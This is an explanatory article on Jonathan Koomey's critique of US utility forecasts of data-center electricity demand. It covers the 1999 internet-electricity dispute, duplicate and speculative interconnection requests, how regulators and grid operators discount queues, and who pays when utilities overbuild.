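# Jonathan Koomey's critique of utility forecasts for data-center electricity demand

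## Koomey's claim and how utilities forecast demand

Jonathan Koomey is an American energy researcher who has studied the electricity use of computers since the early 1990s. He began at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government laboratory in California, and now runs his own firm, Koomey Analytics. Since 2024 he has criticized how US electric utilities predict the electricity needs of data centers, which are buildings full of computers that run websites, store data, and train and run artificial intelligence. Utilities call the electricity that customers draw from the grid "load" and a projection of it a "load forecast". Koomey accepts that data-center load is growing. He disputes that it has caused explosive growth in electricity demand across the country, and that anyone can know how much electricity computing will use more than a few years from now.

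In *Electricity Demand Growth and Data Centers*, Koomey, Schmidt and Das (2025) found no rapid growth in national electricity use in the years up to 2023. They did find growth in some places, including Georgia and Virginia, and they called the future "deeply uncertain". Koomey was blunter in early 2025 on *Catalyst*, a podcast from the energy news outlet Latitude Media. He said that "nobody can predict more than a few years out for computing", and that anyone who claims to know the figure for 2035 is making it up. He allowed that two or three years ahead is different because developers' plans are already visible, though some of those plans will fall through.

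Much depends on what counts as "explosive" growth. The podcast's host, the investor Shayle Kann, asked whether US data-center capacity would double by 2030. Koomey replied that if data centers went from 5% to 10% of US electricity in five years, they would add about 1% a year to national demand, which he called "certainly manageable". He said electric vehicles, heating and industry might add another 1% or 2%, bringing growth to perhaps 3% a year, compared with about 0.5% over the previous two decades. Another doubling would not surprise him, but he thought growth would probably level out after that.

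Even growth of 3% a year, though, compounds to about a third in a decade, compared with 5% at 0.5% a year, so a utility used to the slower rate would find it a large change. It is also faster than the 2.4% a year that the utilities and grid operators in the 2025 report's sample were forecasting in 2023. Koomey's disagreement is easier to see with later forecasts. Grid Strategies' *National Load Growth Report 2025* (2025), a consultancy's tally of utility forecasts, projects that national electricity use will grow by 5.7% a year for five years.

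### The dispute over the internet's electricity use

Koomey traces his distrust of such numbers to an argument that began in May 1999. Mark Mills, a consultant, wrote a report called *The Internet Begins with Coal* for the Greening Earth Society, which got its funding from the coal-centered Western Fuels Association, according to RMI, an energy research nonprofit. Mills and the columnist Peter Huber summarized the report in *Forbes* under the headline "Dig more coal—the PCs are coming". *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (Mills and Lovins, 1999) reproduces the text, including its estimate that creating, storing and moving two megabytes of data used about a pound of coal. Mills estimated that the internet used 8% of US electricity in 1998 and that all computing used 13%, and he expected the digital economy to use half of US electricity within a decade.

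In February 2000 Mills defended these figures before a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives. Without an inventory of machines, he made a rough estimate from a chain of assumptions, a method he compared to working out the size of a stadium crowd from its hot dogs and soft drinks. Koomey (2000), in *Rebuttal to Testimony on 'Kyoto and the Internet'*, answered the testimony almost line by line. He wrote that a ballpark estimate is fine if its assumptions are right.

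Koomey's group at Berkeley had counted instead. They divided office equipment into 11 types and network equipment into six, and for the office machines combined the number in use with the power each drew, its hours of use and its power-saving features. A laboratory press release, reproduced in International Information Programs' *U.S. Lab Study Says Computer Electricity Use Overestimated* (2001), gives the result: 74 terawatt-hours a year, or about 2% of US electricity. Telephone switching equipment and the manufacture of chips and computers brought the share to about 3%, and this is the number to set against Mills's 13%. (The press release also gives Mills's "half" as a forecast for two decades, where Koomey's rebuttal has one.)

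Some of the gap came from errors about hardware. Mills assumed that a personal computer and its monitor drew 1,000 watts, but the laboratory measured 135 watts for a typical pair. In *Initial comments on 'The Internet Begins with Coal'* (1999), Koomey and his colleagues replaced such assumptions with measured values, which cut Mills's total for the internet alone by a factor of about eight. Mills had also argued that the internet's electricity use was counted under a large "other" category in federal statistics on commercial buildings. Koomey replied that just under two-thirds of that category was an accounting correction, and that the remainder included medical equipment and cash machines.

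Koomey's second test required no inventory. If the internet were using so much electricity, growth in national electricity sales should have sped up. Jay Hakes, who ran the federal Energy Information Administration, told the same hearing that sales had grown by 2.6% a year from 1985 to 1995 and by only 2.1% a year since. Koomey considered the slowdown evidence against the claim, but not yet proof.

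Koomey won the argument over the measurement. A later study by the consultancy Arthur D. Little for the US Department of Energy supported the laboratory's count, according to *Wild claims about electricity used by computers that just won't die*, Koomey's own guide to the documents.

The episode made Koomey "pretty skeptical about these kinds of projections", he said on *Catalyst*, because the people promoting them had an interest in the story. In the rebuttal, he had noted that Mills's conclusion, that limits on coal would hurt the economy, conveniently suited a sponsor with ties to coal. The US Environmental Protection Agency, which had its own stake in climate policy, paid for the rebuttal. In *Sorry, wrong number*, Koomey, Calwell, Laitner and colleagues (2002) also examined four widely cited energy statistics, including Mills's, and traced how wrong or misleading figures had come to influence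 policy debates.

The comparison with today is limited because Mills was wrong about electricity use at the time, which could be checked with a wattmeter. Current use is much less disputed. Koomey belonged to the Berkeley Lab team that estimated data centers used 4.4% of US electricity in 2023, roughly double their share a few years earlier. His second test also has a weakness, which he acknowledged on *Catalyst*. National totals stayed flat over the same years and did not reveal that doubling, since savings in one kind of load can mask growth in another.

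### Why computing is hard to forecast

After 2000, data-center electricity use did grow fast. It doubled by 2005, from a small base. Operators then turned to efficiency, and from 2010 to 2018, by Koomey's account, the output of the world's data centers rose about sixfold while their electricity use rose 6%. He explains both periods with two quantities. One is service demand, his term for the amount of computing that people want done. The other is the electricity that each computation takes:

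electricity use = service demand × electricity per computation

From 2010 to 2018, the number of computations in data centers grew sixfold while their electricity use rose only 6%, so electricity per computation must have fallen by about 82%.

Small differences in either factor compound quickly. Suppose demand for computing doubles every year for five years, a 32-fold rise. In *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time*, Koomey recalls his best-known finding, from 2011, that the efficiency of computing had doubled about every 1.6 years since the first computers. At that pace, electricity use in the example would rise less than fourfold. But the 2025 report puts the pace since 2000 at one doubling every 2.6 years, which would make electricity use rise more than eightfold. A forecaster who is unsure of both the pace of efficiency gains and the growth in demand has very little basis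 for an estimate ten years ahead.

Even past electricity use by data centers is uncertain. Koomey told Kann that the International Energy Agency published two estimates in 2024 of their worldwide use in 2022, and that the January estimate was 50% higher than the October one. Companies keep much of the data secret and release the rest late.

Kann objected that the energy savings achieved after 2010 may not be repeated. Much of them came from moving work out of wasteful corporate server rooms into giant, well-run data centers, which the industry can do only once. Koomey replied that software, algorithms and specialized chips still offer large gains and that companies will look for them once power becomes scarce, but he would not say when.

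### What a load forecast is for

A utility supplies electricity to the homes and businesses in a territory. It runs the local wires and either owns power plants or buys electricity from those who do. For most private utilities, a state commission approves spending and sets prices, and all the customers, called ratepayers, repay the approved costs through their bills over many years. Grid operators, such as PJM in the mid-Atlantic region, run the high-voltage network across many utilities.

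Because supply has to match load at every moment, utilities track both power and energy. Power is the rate at which customers draw electricity at one instant, measured in megawatts or gigawatts (1 gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts). Energy is power added up over time. A data center that draws 100 megawatts at its peak and 80 on average uses about 0.7 terawatt-hours in a year. Its load factor, average power divided by peak power, is 0.8, which is high because the machines run through the night while most households sleep.

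Peak power determines how many power plants and lines a utility needs, while energy determines how much fuel it burns and how much electricity it sells. In the forecasts that Grid Strategies compiled, energy grows by 5.7% a year but peak power by only 3.7%, probably because data centers run so steadily. Koomey's statements about national growth mostly concern energy, so they are not enough to determine how many power plants a region needs for its hour of highest demand.

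Utilities start planning with a load forecast. In many states, a utility must file an integrated resource plan, which compares ways of meeting the forecast load, such as a gas plant, a solar farm with batteries, or a program to reduce demand. The forecast has to reach far ahead because the equipment takes years to build and lasts for decades. Large power plants need three to five years for permits, purchasing and construction, and major transmission lines can need ten or more, according to St. John's article for the news site Canary Media, *Utilities are flying blind on data center demand. That's a big problem*. Kann spoke of planning cycles of 20 or 30 years.

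This suited the customers that utilities were used to. A factory or a housing development takes several years to get from an idea to a working connection, so the utility could build at the same time. A data center that uses as much electricity as a small city can be built in about a year. The utility must either start work before it knows whether the customer will come, or wait and have nothing ready if the customer does. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact* (2026) points out that a forecast that is too high can lead to wasted investment and higher bills, while one that is too low raises the risk of blackouts.

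BloombergNEF's recent revisions show how unsteady long-range forecasts are. In July 2026 the research firm put US data-center demand in 2035 at 194 gigawatts (James 2026, *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035*). Seven months earlier it had forecast 106 gigawatts, already 36% above its April 2025 projection. These changes support Koomey's view that nobody can forecast demand that far ahead. Every revision was upward, however, so they are not evidence that forecasts run too high.

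Koomey concedes that utilities still need long-term forecasts, but he suggests relying on them less. A utility can ask a data center for money up front, or for a take-or-pay contract, under which the customer pays for a set amount of power whether or not it uses it. He argues that developers who refuse are probably less serious, so the contract improves the forecast as well as protecting everyone else. *Building Resilient Foundations for Large Loads* (Eberle and Kadoch, 2026), written for the Regulatory Assistance Project, an advisory group, puts more weight on planning for several possible futures at once.

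### What Koomey has said since 2024

Koomey first discussed the new forecasts at length on the podcast *Shift Key* on April 3, 2024. The hosts' description, which he reposted in *I appeared on the Shift Key Podcast* (Koomey, 2024), asks whether talk of AI overwhelming the grid is true or "a sales pitch meant to build more gas plants". Koomey came close to saying the latter himself in a later blog post recommending another podcast, *If you think new electricity load growth is a crisis, think again*. He wrote that there are many reasons to believe utilities are "fanning the crisis mentality" out of self-interest and on incomplete data.

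The February 2025 report has none of that tone. Koomey wrote it with Zachary Schmidt of his own firm and Tanya Das of the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank. They added the comparison of past forecasts with actual generation and a short warning that developers query several utilities before choosing a site. They also welcomed the steps utilities were taking to screen projects.

Koomey repeated the warning to St. John soon afterwards, saying that a developer may approach five or more utilities and build only one data center. He also said that "nobody should be paying for this except the data centers". In the same article, Mario Sawaya of the engineering firm AECOM described "a bit of a gold rush", and the claim that utilities have incentives to inflate their forecasts was St. John's own. In the *Catalyst* interview, from the same months, Koomey added the limit of a few years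 and argued for stricter contracts.

In March 2026 Koomey, Schmidt and three co-authors published a guide for state regulators with GridLab, a nonprofit that gives technical advice on the grid. The wording is milder than in the interviews. In his summary, *Separating fact from fiction in data center electricity forecasts*, Koomey (2026) refers to "open questions" about inflated or duplicate requests, which "may lead to over-estimation", and asks regulators to examine the assumptions behind any forecast of explosive growth.

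In his 2026 post *Our latest summary and graphs about US energy, electricity, and GDP*, Koomey reported that US electricity use grew by 2.1% in 2024 and 2.4% in 2025, after no growth from 2018 to 2023. He attributed part of the rise to data centers but still did not consider it explosive. That August, in *My keynote address for the Ohio Manufacturers' Association*, he said that only one of Ohio's four large utility areas, AEP Ohio's, showed significant growth. He called explosive growth "a local phenomenon, one fanned by media attention". Since early 2025, his emphasis has shifted from the lack of rapid national growth to moderate growth nationally and fast growth in a few regions.

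### Who pays for his research

NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips, paid for the 2025 report. Its acknowledgments also list funders of Koomey's other work on data-center electricity: Berkeley Lab, the chip maker AMD, Amazon, the chip-design software company Cadence, and Microsoft. On his blog, Koomey (2026) thanked Amazon Web Services for funding two papers on data-center water use.

These companies have reasons to like some of what Koomey says. Public worry about electricity makes data centers harder to build, and finding that national demand is growing only modestly eases that worry. Chip makers sell each new generation of chips partly on its efficiency. Large customers also dislike paying for infrastructure they don't need. Microsoft complained in 2024 that Georgia Power's approach risked overestimating demand.

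Other parts of his argument go against his funders' interests. NVIDIA's share price depends on people expecting enormous demand for AI, and Koomey told Kann that forecasters too often treat "NVIDIA's business plan" as their growth forecast. He doubts that demand for AI is close to infinite. He also wants data centers to pay the full cost of serving them, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft have bargained with utilities over those terms. The figures on past demand come from federal filings that anyone can download, so readers can check them without trusting him or his funders. His judgment that efficiency will catch up with demand is harder to check, and a chip maker would welcome it more than any other part of his argument.

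## How duplicate and speculative requests inflate a forecast

A utility usually first hears of a data center when a developer asks whether a site could get, say, 300 megawatts by 2029. The developer then files an interconnection request, a formal application to draw that much power from the grid, and the utility's engineers work out which lines and substations they would have to add. If both sides are satisfied, they sign a service agreement. The requests on file at a utility or grid operator make up its queue, and its forecasters have to decide how much of the requested power to count as future demand.

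Developers have good reasons to file requests early and in several places, so a queue can grow without anyone lying. A company's position in the queue can determine how soon it gets power. The Next Web's *Texas has 474GW of data centre requests* explains that a developer that waits until its project is fully funded may be behind someone who filed two years earlier on speculation. Flexential, a data-center developer, often negotiates with several power providers at once to learn which can serve it first, according to Latitude Media.

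### From a request to a forecast

The usual way to turn requests into a forecast is to discount them:

expected load = requested megawatts × chance of completion × share of requested power actually drawn × share of the build-up reached by that year

The third term is there because data centers rarely draw all the power they reserve, and the last because operators take years to fill a building with servers.

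In December 2025, seven California utilities reported data-center requests for 23,278 MW, according to the California Energy Commission's *Supporting Document for the 2025 IEPR Forecast* (2026). Existing data centers in the state peak at about 1,000 MW. The commission's staff sorted the requests by how far each had progressed and estimated each group's chance of completion. They use the main forecast to plan the state's power supply and a higher scenario to plan local power lines.

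| Stage | Requested (MW) | Chance of completion, main forecast | Chance of completion, higher scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed agreement | 5,086 | 70% | 100% |
| Active application | 9,587 | 33% | 50% |
| Inquiry | 8,604 | 0% | 10% |

Staff also assume that a finished data center will peak at 67% of the power it requested. That is the upper end of what Silicon Valley Power, a utility with long experience of data centers, has seen among its customers. The main forecast for active applications is therefore 9,587 × 0.67 × 0.33 = 2,120 MW. If a developer has given no believable schedule, staff phase the load in evenly over seven years. In the main forecast, the 23,278 MW of requests adds 4,855 MW of load by 2040, or 21% of the amount requested. In the higher scenario, it adds 7,381 MW.

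Staff set the completion rates partly by judgment. Utilities advised them on past completions, withdrawals and possible duplicates, but staff acknowledge that California has a limited record of large data centers. Raising the rate for active applications from 33% to 50% adds 1,092 MW, more than the peak demand of all the state's existing data centers.

Staff made one exception, for Silicon Valley Power's own queue, where they count every project at 100% whatever its stage. When a project there drops out, another soon takes its place. This limits Koomey's argument, because where applicants keep coming, individual projects can fail without reducing the total load.

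### One project, five utilities

Koomey's five-utility example is about the chance that a requested project gets built. If a developer pitches one 500 MW data center to five utilities, it adds 2,500 MW to their combined queues. If the developer is certain to build at one of the five sites and each is equally likely, each utility should weight the request at 20%. Each then forecasts 100 MW, and the five forecasts add up to the correct 500 MW.

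A forecaster who sees a well-financed company with a detailed plan may well put the chance that it will build locally at 60%. If five forecasters do this for the same 500 MW project, their forecasts total 1,500 MW, three times the load that will appear. None of them could find the mistake in their own files, because the project is as solid as it looks and they are wrong only about where it will go.

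Even with correct weights, each utility plans for 100 MW but will get either nothing or 500 MW, so one ends up 400 MW short while four have 100 MW to spare. A long queue helps average this out. A utility with 50 such requests would expect ten data centers, and would usually get between seven and 13 if the developers' decisions were independent. But they are not independent. In *Forecasting for Large Loads*, written for an industry task force, Wilson and Meyer (2025) point out that a few very large technology firms are developing many sites at once, so a change of plan at one firm can alter a utility's needs more than other customers' cancellations would.

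A utility generally can't calculate the 20% directly because it can't see the other four requests. Developers seldom reveal their alternative sites, and utilities rarely share customer data with each other. Koomey told St. John that national or regional tracking could help, but that no public version exists. A utility does have its own record of how many past requests turned into customers, which already reflects how much developers shopped around at the time. That record stops being a good guide when developers shop around more. If they used to try two utilities and now try five, the old completion rate of 50% is two and a half times too high.

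Wilson and Meyer support the first half of Koomey's mechanism, writing that individual developers often apply to several utilities while planning to complete only some of the projects. Nobody knows how large the overlap is. Industry insiders who spoke to Latitude Media guessed that some companies start dozens of requests at once. In September 2025 David Rosner, then chairman of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, asked the regional grid operators how they avoid counting requests twice.

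Some states have begun to look for duplicate requests. A Texas bill introduced in 2025 would require large customers to disclose whether they were pursuing other connections. Pennsylvania's Load Forecast Accountability Act gives state regulators access to utilities' contracts with customers and encourages the regulators to compare information with other states. These rules may still miss duplicates that come from different developers. Several developers, each with its own site, can request power in the hope of signing the same technology company as a tenant, and each could truthfully report having no other request.

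### Projects that may be built nowhere

A speculative request comes from a project without a committed tenant, financing or site, and it may never lead to any load, whereas a duplicate request at least represents a data center that someone means to build. In Texas, developers and utilities complained to Argus Media of "ghost" applications from land speculators who want a free option on power. Land with a grid connection is valuable, so if applying costs almost nothing, a landowner can apply first and look for a data-center company later.

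If the 500 MW project in the example above has a 50% chance of going ahead anywhere, each of the five utilities should weight it at 10% instead of 20%. A forecaster who corrected perfectly for duplicates but not for speculation would still predict twice the expected load.

Texas has the largest known queue. Requests to connect to the state's grid rose from about 48 gigawatts in 2023 to more than 474 gigawatts, over five times the grid's record peak demand, according to a Reuters analysis published in BNN Bloomberg, *Texas’ halt on powering data centres reflects U.S. reckoning over ‘ghost’ demand* (2026). The total includes other large customers, but data centers made up almost 90% of the queue when it stood at 438 gigawatts in June 2026, according to Walton's *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process* (2026). Governor Greg Abbott then ordered an audit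 of every data center in the queue. The audit led the grid operator to delay its review of the first batch of projects, Walton reported that August in *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause* (2026).

Reuters also counted about 270 gigawatts of requests at ten large utilities outside Texas, which brings the total above 700 gigawatts, more than ten times estimates of what US data centers use now. Like the queues themselves, this total can include duplicates, since a project pitched in both Texas and Ohio would count twice. It also combines figures that aren't comparable, because some utilities report only signed contracts while others include inquiries, according to the fuller text in Allwork.Space's *AI Infrastructure Boom Hits A New Bottleneck* (2026).

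James Burke, the chief executive of the power company Vistra, said in November 2026 that queues "were overstated across the country and especially in ERCOT", the Texas grid, and blamed speculation by developers (Howland 2026, *Midterms provide clarity on data center development*). Vistra profits from rising demand, which makes the admission more credible, but it also owns power plants and would gain if planners decided that fewer new ones were needed.

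Exelon, which owns utilities in Illinois and the Mid-Atlantic, has published estimates of how much of its pipeline is likely. One of them, quoted in the trade commentary *Phantom Data Centers Didn’t Break the Power Grid*, put the likely share of a 65-gigawatt pipeline through 2040 at 22%, or about 14 gigawatts. Exelon's tally of "high probability" data-center load fell from 18 gigawatts to 11 after the company began to ask developers for firmer financial commitments, according to the Ohio Manufacturers’ Association's *Exelon’s 40% Forecast Drop Offers a Warning for Ohio* (2026). The association lobbies for large electricity users, who want lower forecasts, but Reuters reported the same 40% drop from Exelon's investor presentation of July 30, 2026.

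Even the 11 gigawatts is only partly secured. According to BTW Media, about 40% of it has agreements backed by collateral, roughly $1 billion in all, and the rest qualifies because its design is well advanced. Exelon lists another 25 gigawatts as under study or waiting for study. The drop shows that the company had been calling some projects highly probable before their developers had committed much money, but how many of the remaining projects will open is still uncertain.

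### How utilities discount their queues

Utilities can fairly respond to the alarming queue figures by saying that they don't count every request as future demand. Wilson and Meyer, whose project team included staff from Dominion, Duke and Pacific Gas & Electric, put the national pipeline at several hundred gigawatts. The combined utility forecast for growth in peak load by 2030 was 166 gigawatts across all types of customers. Forecasters had already excluded or discounted most of the requests.

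Utilities adjust for duplicate and speculative requests in different ways. AEP Ohio counts only projects with signed agreements, according to Bessasparis, Ramirez and colleagues (2025) in *Forecasting Large Loads in the Age of AI and Data Centers*. Georgia Power assigns odds to where each developer will build, which supplier the developer will choose, when the project will open and how much power it will use. It then runs thousands of simulations and takes the middle result. The odds on location allow for the shopping around that Koomey describes, though someone still has to guess them.

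PJM, the Mid-Atlantic grid operator, accepts a project due within three years only if the developer has made a firm commitment, such as a service contract or a commitment to build. PJM marks down later projects that haven't reached certain milestones. In January 2026 PJM cut its demand outlook but still expected growth of 17% by 2030, according to Energy Connects' *Key US Power Grid Cuts Demand Outlook on Overstated AI Boom*.

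Texas has gone furthest in checking requests against actual outcomes. Its grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), found that 55.4% of the large projects due in service in 2024 were running by February 2025. Data centers with start dates from 2022 to 2024 were drawing 49.8% of the power they had requested, though that share could rise because some may still have been adding servers. ERCOT now assumes that projects will be six months late and will draw half the power they requested. As a result, its adjusted forecast for 2030 includes 37% of the requested load.

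RMI's 2026 review of these methods, *Planners Have Tools to Manage Large Load Forecast Uncertainty. Are They Working?*, cautiously concludes that they are. Most of its evidence is that forecasts shrank after utilities introduced stricter rules, but a smaller forecast is not necessarily more accurate, and nobody can check a forecast for 2030 yet. Only in the ERCOT case did a planner compare requests with the load that appeared.

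The review also shows how much a forecast still depends on judgment. In May 2026 Georgia Power's pipeline for 2032 exceeded 68 gigawatts, about four times the highest demand the utility has served, and more than 60 gigawatts of it had no binding commitment. If the utility misjudged those early projects' chance of completion by five percentage points, its forecast would move by 3 gigawatts, before adjusting for the share of requested power they would draw.

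### Are the discounted forecasts still too high?

The best-known test is in *Power Demand Forecasts Revised Up for Third Year Running*, a Grid Strategies report by Wilson, Meyer and colleagues (2025). They attributed about 90 of the 166 gigawatts of forecast growth to data centers and compared that with estimates made in other ways. The investment bank TD Cowen had projected 65 gigawatts of new demand by 2030, based on expected shipments of computer chips. Cleanview, which tracks individual projects, listed about 60 gigawatts due to open before 2029. Wilson, Meyer and colleagues concluded that utilities were probably overstating data-center growth by about 25 gigawatts, or about 40%.

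Chips make a good cross-check on duplicate requests because each chip can run in only one place, even if a developer files five requests for the same data center.

The 65-gigawatt figure was already old when Grid Strategies used it, though, because TD Cowen had published it in mid-2024. In the autumn of 2025, S&P Global (2025) forecast that data centers' demand for utility power would rise from 61.8 gigawatts that year to 134.4 in 2030. That is an increase of about 73 gigawatts, even without most corporate server rooms, and it reduces the excess to about 17 gigawatts. *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026), from the utility industry's research institute, EPRI, gives a range for 2030 that is 60% higher than in EPRI's earlier scenarios. Some market analysts also draw on utility forecasts and developers' plans, so their estimates are not entirely independent of the forecasts they are used to check.

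The comparison does not show what causes the gap either. In *Data-center power forecasts climb to unreachable heights*, St. John mainly suspects double-counting and speculative proposals. Late construction could produce the same gap. RMI cites a May 2026 JP Morgan analysis which found that work had not begun on more than 60% of the data-center capacity planned for 2027. If delays are the cause, much of the load would still arrive, but after 2030.

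Wilson, Meyer and colleagues also found an oddity in the energy forecasts. They imply a load factor of 96% for all new load, meaning that its average draw would be 96% of the growth in peak load. By their other numbers, the country has a peak of about 830 gigawatts and a system load factor of 60%, so it draws roughly 498 gigawatts on average. Growth of 32% would add 159 gigawatts to that average, which is 96% of the 166-gigawatt growth in peak load.

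Real data centers run less steadily. Dominion reported a load factor of 82% for its large data centers in 2024, and Duke plans for 80%. John Wilson called the higher figure "unrealistic", according to Energy Central's *Some load forecasts using ‘unrealistically high load factors’*, because even AI data centers need to stop for maintenance. Running 90 gigawatts of data centers at 100% instead of 82% would use about 140 terawatt-hours more a year. Such an error would exaggerate growth in national electricity use, the number Koomey most often disputes, without changing the forecast peak.

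Data centers don't account for all of the 96%, however. In New York, electric heating adds a lot of energy use in winter but little to the summer peak, which pushes the load factor of the state's new load to 150%.

### The AEP Ohio tariff

AEP Ohio had requests for 30 gigawatts of data-center load, nearly three times its usual peak of 10.5 gigawatts. In October 2024 it backed a settlement with strict terms for data centers. Google, Meta, Microsoft and others filed a counterproposal that kept minimum payments but loosened some other conditions. In 2025 state regulators approved a tariff that requires a data center to pay for at least 85% of the energy it requested, even if it uses less, for 12 years. The developer must also show it can afford the project, pay a nonrefundable fee of up to $100,000 for the connection study, and pay an exit fee if it breaks the contract.

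By September 2025 the requests to AEP Ohio had fallen from 30 gigawatts to 13, according to Bessasparis and colleagues. RMI reports that developers then signed new contracts for 5.6 gigawatts, on top of the 12.2 gigawatts already under contract. The utility's forecast for 2030 fell by only about a third, to 7.6 gigawatts, because it had never included most of the requests. RMI calls the 7.6 gigawatts system-wide demand, but that is less than the utility's existing peak, so the figure is almost certainly the large-customer part.

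Much of the missing 17 gigawatts probably came from phantom data centers, the industry's term for requested projects that will not be built where the developer asked. A developer with a tenant and financing has much less reason to give up its place over a study fee. But some serious developers might have found the 12-year commitment too expensive and moved to another state, where the same data centers will still need power. Others may have reduced their requests because the 85% minimum makes it expensive to ask for more power than they need. Telling these cases apart would require following each withdrawn project through the kind of public tracking that Koomey says is missing.

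The case does fit his argument on *Catalyst* that developers who refuse to commit money are probably less serious. Brian Fitzsimons, whose company GridUnity sells software for managing these queues, similarly argues for fees that rise as a request advances, to "get people to put chips on the table". At one of GridUnity's customers, among the largest US utilities, applicants canceled nearly 30% of the requests they filed in 2024.

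The tariff's study fee and minimum payment deter different applicants. Five study fees of $100,000 come to $500,000, which might put off a landowner with no tenant but is trivial to a company planning a 500 MW data center. The minimum payment makes duplicates expensive for that company too. A developer who signed on the same terms with five utilities would owe each of them for 425 MW, or 2,125 MW in total, to run a single 500 MW site. It can still file five inquiries, but it has to choose one utility before it signs. Wilson and Meyer doubt that financial terms alone can remove the uncertainty, because the largest technology companies are rich enough to sign a contract and later walk away.

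## Why utilities may overbuild and who pays

An inflated forecast costs customers money only when someone builds a plant or sets a price based on it. A utility can lose money by overbuilding, but the way regulators set its revenue also gives it a reason to take that risk.

### How a regulated utility earns money

State regulators let a private utility collect enough each year to cover its costs and pay its investors:

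yearly revenue = operating costs + depreciation + allowed return × rate base

Operating costs include fuel, wages, upkeep and taxes. Depreciation is the yearly charge through which customers repay the cost of a plant or power line over its life. The rate base is the investment that customers have not yet repaid, and the allowed return is the percentage that lenders and shareholders earn on it.

Utilities earn a profit on capital investments such as power plants, but not on fuel. If a utility spends $100 million on fuel, customers repay that amount. If it spends $100 million on a plant, customers also pay a return on the outstanding balance for decades. Building benefits shareholders whenever the allowed return is higher than the return investors would have accepted. The utility has to show regulators that customers need the plant, and a high load forecast helps it do so.

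In his blog post on the supposed crisis, Koomey attributed the utilities' claims to "self interested reasons" but did not spell them out. St. John pointed to profit in the Canary Media article, writing that most utilities earn "guaranteed profits" on what they build. "Guaranteed" is too strong. Eliza Martin of Harvard Law School, interviewed by Roberts (2025) in *Who is paying for all that data center power?*, described what utilities get as "an opportunity to earn" a return.

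Utilities can lose that opportunity if regulators decide that a plant was unnecessary or too expensive. *Electricity Demand Growth and Forecasting in a Time of Change* (Tsuchida, Lam and colleagues, 2024), a report from the consultancy Brattle, says that after utilities overestimated demand before the 1980s, regulators refused 50 times to let them recover construction costs, totaling more than $19 billion for 37 plants, and two utilities went bankrupt. Cost overruns were part of the reason. By 1989 the economist Paul Joskow saw few utilities willing to build large plants, even where customers needed them.

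Lenders can also discourage overbuilding by charging more when a utility depends on a few risky customers. But regulators usually judge an investment by what the utility could reasonably have known at the time, so a forecast they accepted then can protect the utility later.

Koomey separately accuses management consultancies of having a motive to forecast high demand. Boston Consulting Group, for example, had suggested that data centers could use as much power by 2030 as two-thirds of US households. Consultancies sell services to the companies that would benefit from a boom, and as Koomey told St. John, "You get attention when you make aggressive forecasts." Skeptical forecasts get attention too, and Koomey also runs a consultancy. These motives are a reason to check both sides' numbers, but they don't show that the numbers are wrong.

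### A plant that outlasts its customer

A hypothetical utility builds a $1 billion power plant for one data center, depreciates it evenly over 30 years and earns a 7% return. In the first year, customers owe $33 million in depreciation and $70 million in return, or about $103 million before fuel, taxes and upkeep. That amount shrinks each year as depreciation reduces the rate base.

If the data center leaves after 12 years, the utility still has $600 million to recover. The plant may now be a stranded asset, meaning it has lost its customer before its cost has been recovered. Other ratepayers would owe about $75 million in the next year and a total of $999 million over the remaining 18 years, made up of the $600 million and a $399 million return.

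A minimum bill protects them only while the contract lasts. The table applies two sets of terms to the same plant, assuming that a full bill would exactly cover the plant's yearly cost and that the data center uses no power. The first set follows AEP Ohio's tariff, and the second follows the generation terms that Dominion will introduce in Virginia in 2027.

| Contract | Data center pays | Unpaid during the contract | Still to recover afterwards |
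|---|---|---|---|
| 12 years, 85% minimum | $923 million | $163 million | $600 million |
| 14 years, 60% minimum | $741 million | $494 million | $533 million |

If a data center used all the power it had reserved, nothing would go unpaid during the contract, but the last column would be the same.

The last column is not necessarily a loss, because another data center might take over the power or the utility might sell it elsewhere. Both are easiest when one customer fails in a growing market. If demand for AI fell sharply, many data centers could leave at once, and utilities would have the most power to resell when buyers were hardest to find.

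### The Washington reactors

The Pacific Northwest has already had a failure of this kind. Its electricity demand had grown by 7% a year for 20 years, doubling every decade, and forecasters in the late 1960s and early 1970s assumed that this growth would continue. The Washington Public Power Supply System began building five nuclear reactors to meet the expected shortage. Growth slowed after the energy shocks of the mid-1970s, and the agency finished only one reactor. In July 1983 it announced that it could not repay $2.25 billion in bonds, which promptly lost almost 90% of their value. Some customers in the region still pay for reactors that never produced electricity, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

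The agency was a public body with no shareholders, so it didn't have the profit motive that St. John describes. It overbuilt because it relied on a sincere but mistaken forecast. Today's utilities can build gas plants much faster than reactors, so a forecast has less time to go wrong before the plant opens. But customers must still pay for the plant for decades afterwards.

### Higher prices before anything is built

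In much of the mid-Atlantic region, the local utility owns the wires but not the power plants. PJM, the grid operator, holds capacity auctions in which plant owners sell a commitment that their plants will be available in a future year. PJM bases the amount it buys on its forecast of peak load, plus a reserve. When supply is tight, a higher forecast raises the price of all the capacity sold, including capacity from plants that have been running for decades.

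PJM's capacity price rose from $28.92 per megawatt-day for 2024/25 to $269.92 for 2025/26 and $325 for 2028/29, according to its *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). The total value of the auctions rose from $2.2 billion to $16.4 billion. Customers do not pay all of that, because some suppliers own plants or have contracts that protect them from the auction price.

PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, estimates what PJM's capacity auctions would have cost without data centers. It attributed $6.5 billion of the cost of the December 2025 auction to data centers, including $6.2 billion to those not yet built, Utility Dive reported in January 2026. It attributed another $6.3 billion to data centers in the July 2026 auction, which brought the total over four auctions to $29.4 billion, or 46% of all capacity charges, according to a later Utility Dive report.

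Those billions are not the cost of data centers that will never be built, because many of the unbuilt projects will open. The monitor's president, Joe Bowring, said in *The AI bubble may be showing up in an unexpected place* (Levy, 2025) that nobody knew which parts of the forecast were speculative or double-counted. The last auction also reached the price cap of $325, and PJM estimates that the price would otherwise have been about $555. With a slightly lower forecast, the price would probably still have reached the cap, and customers would have saved nothing.

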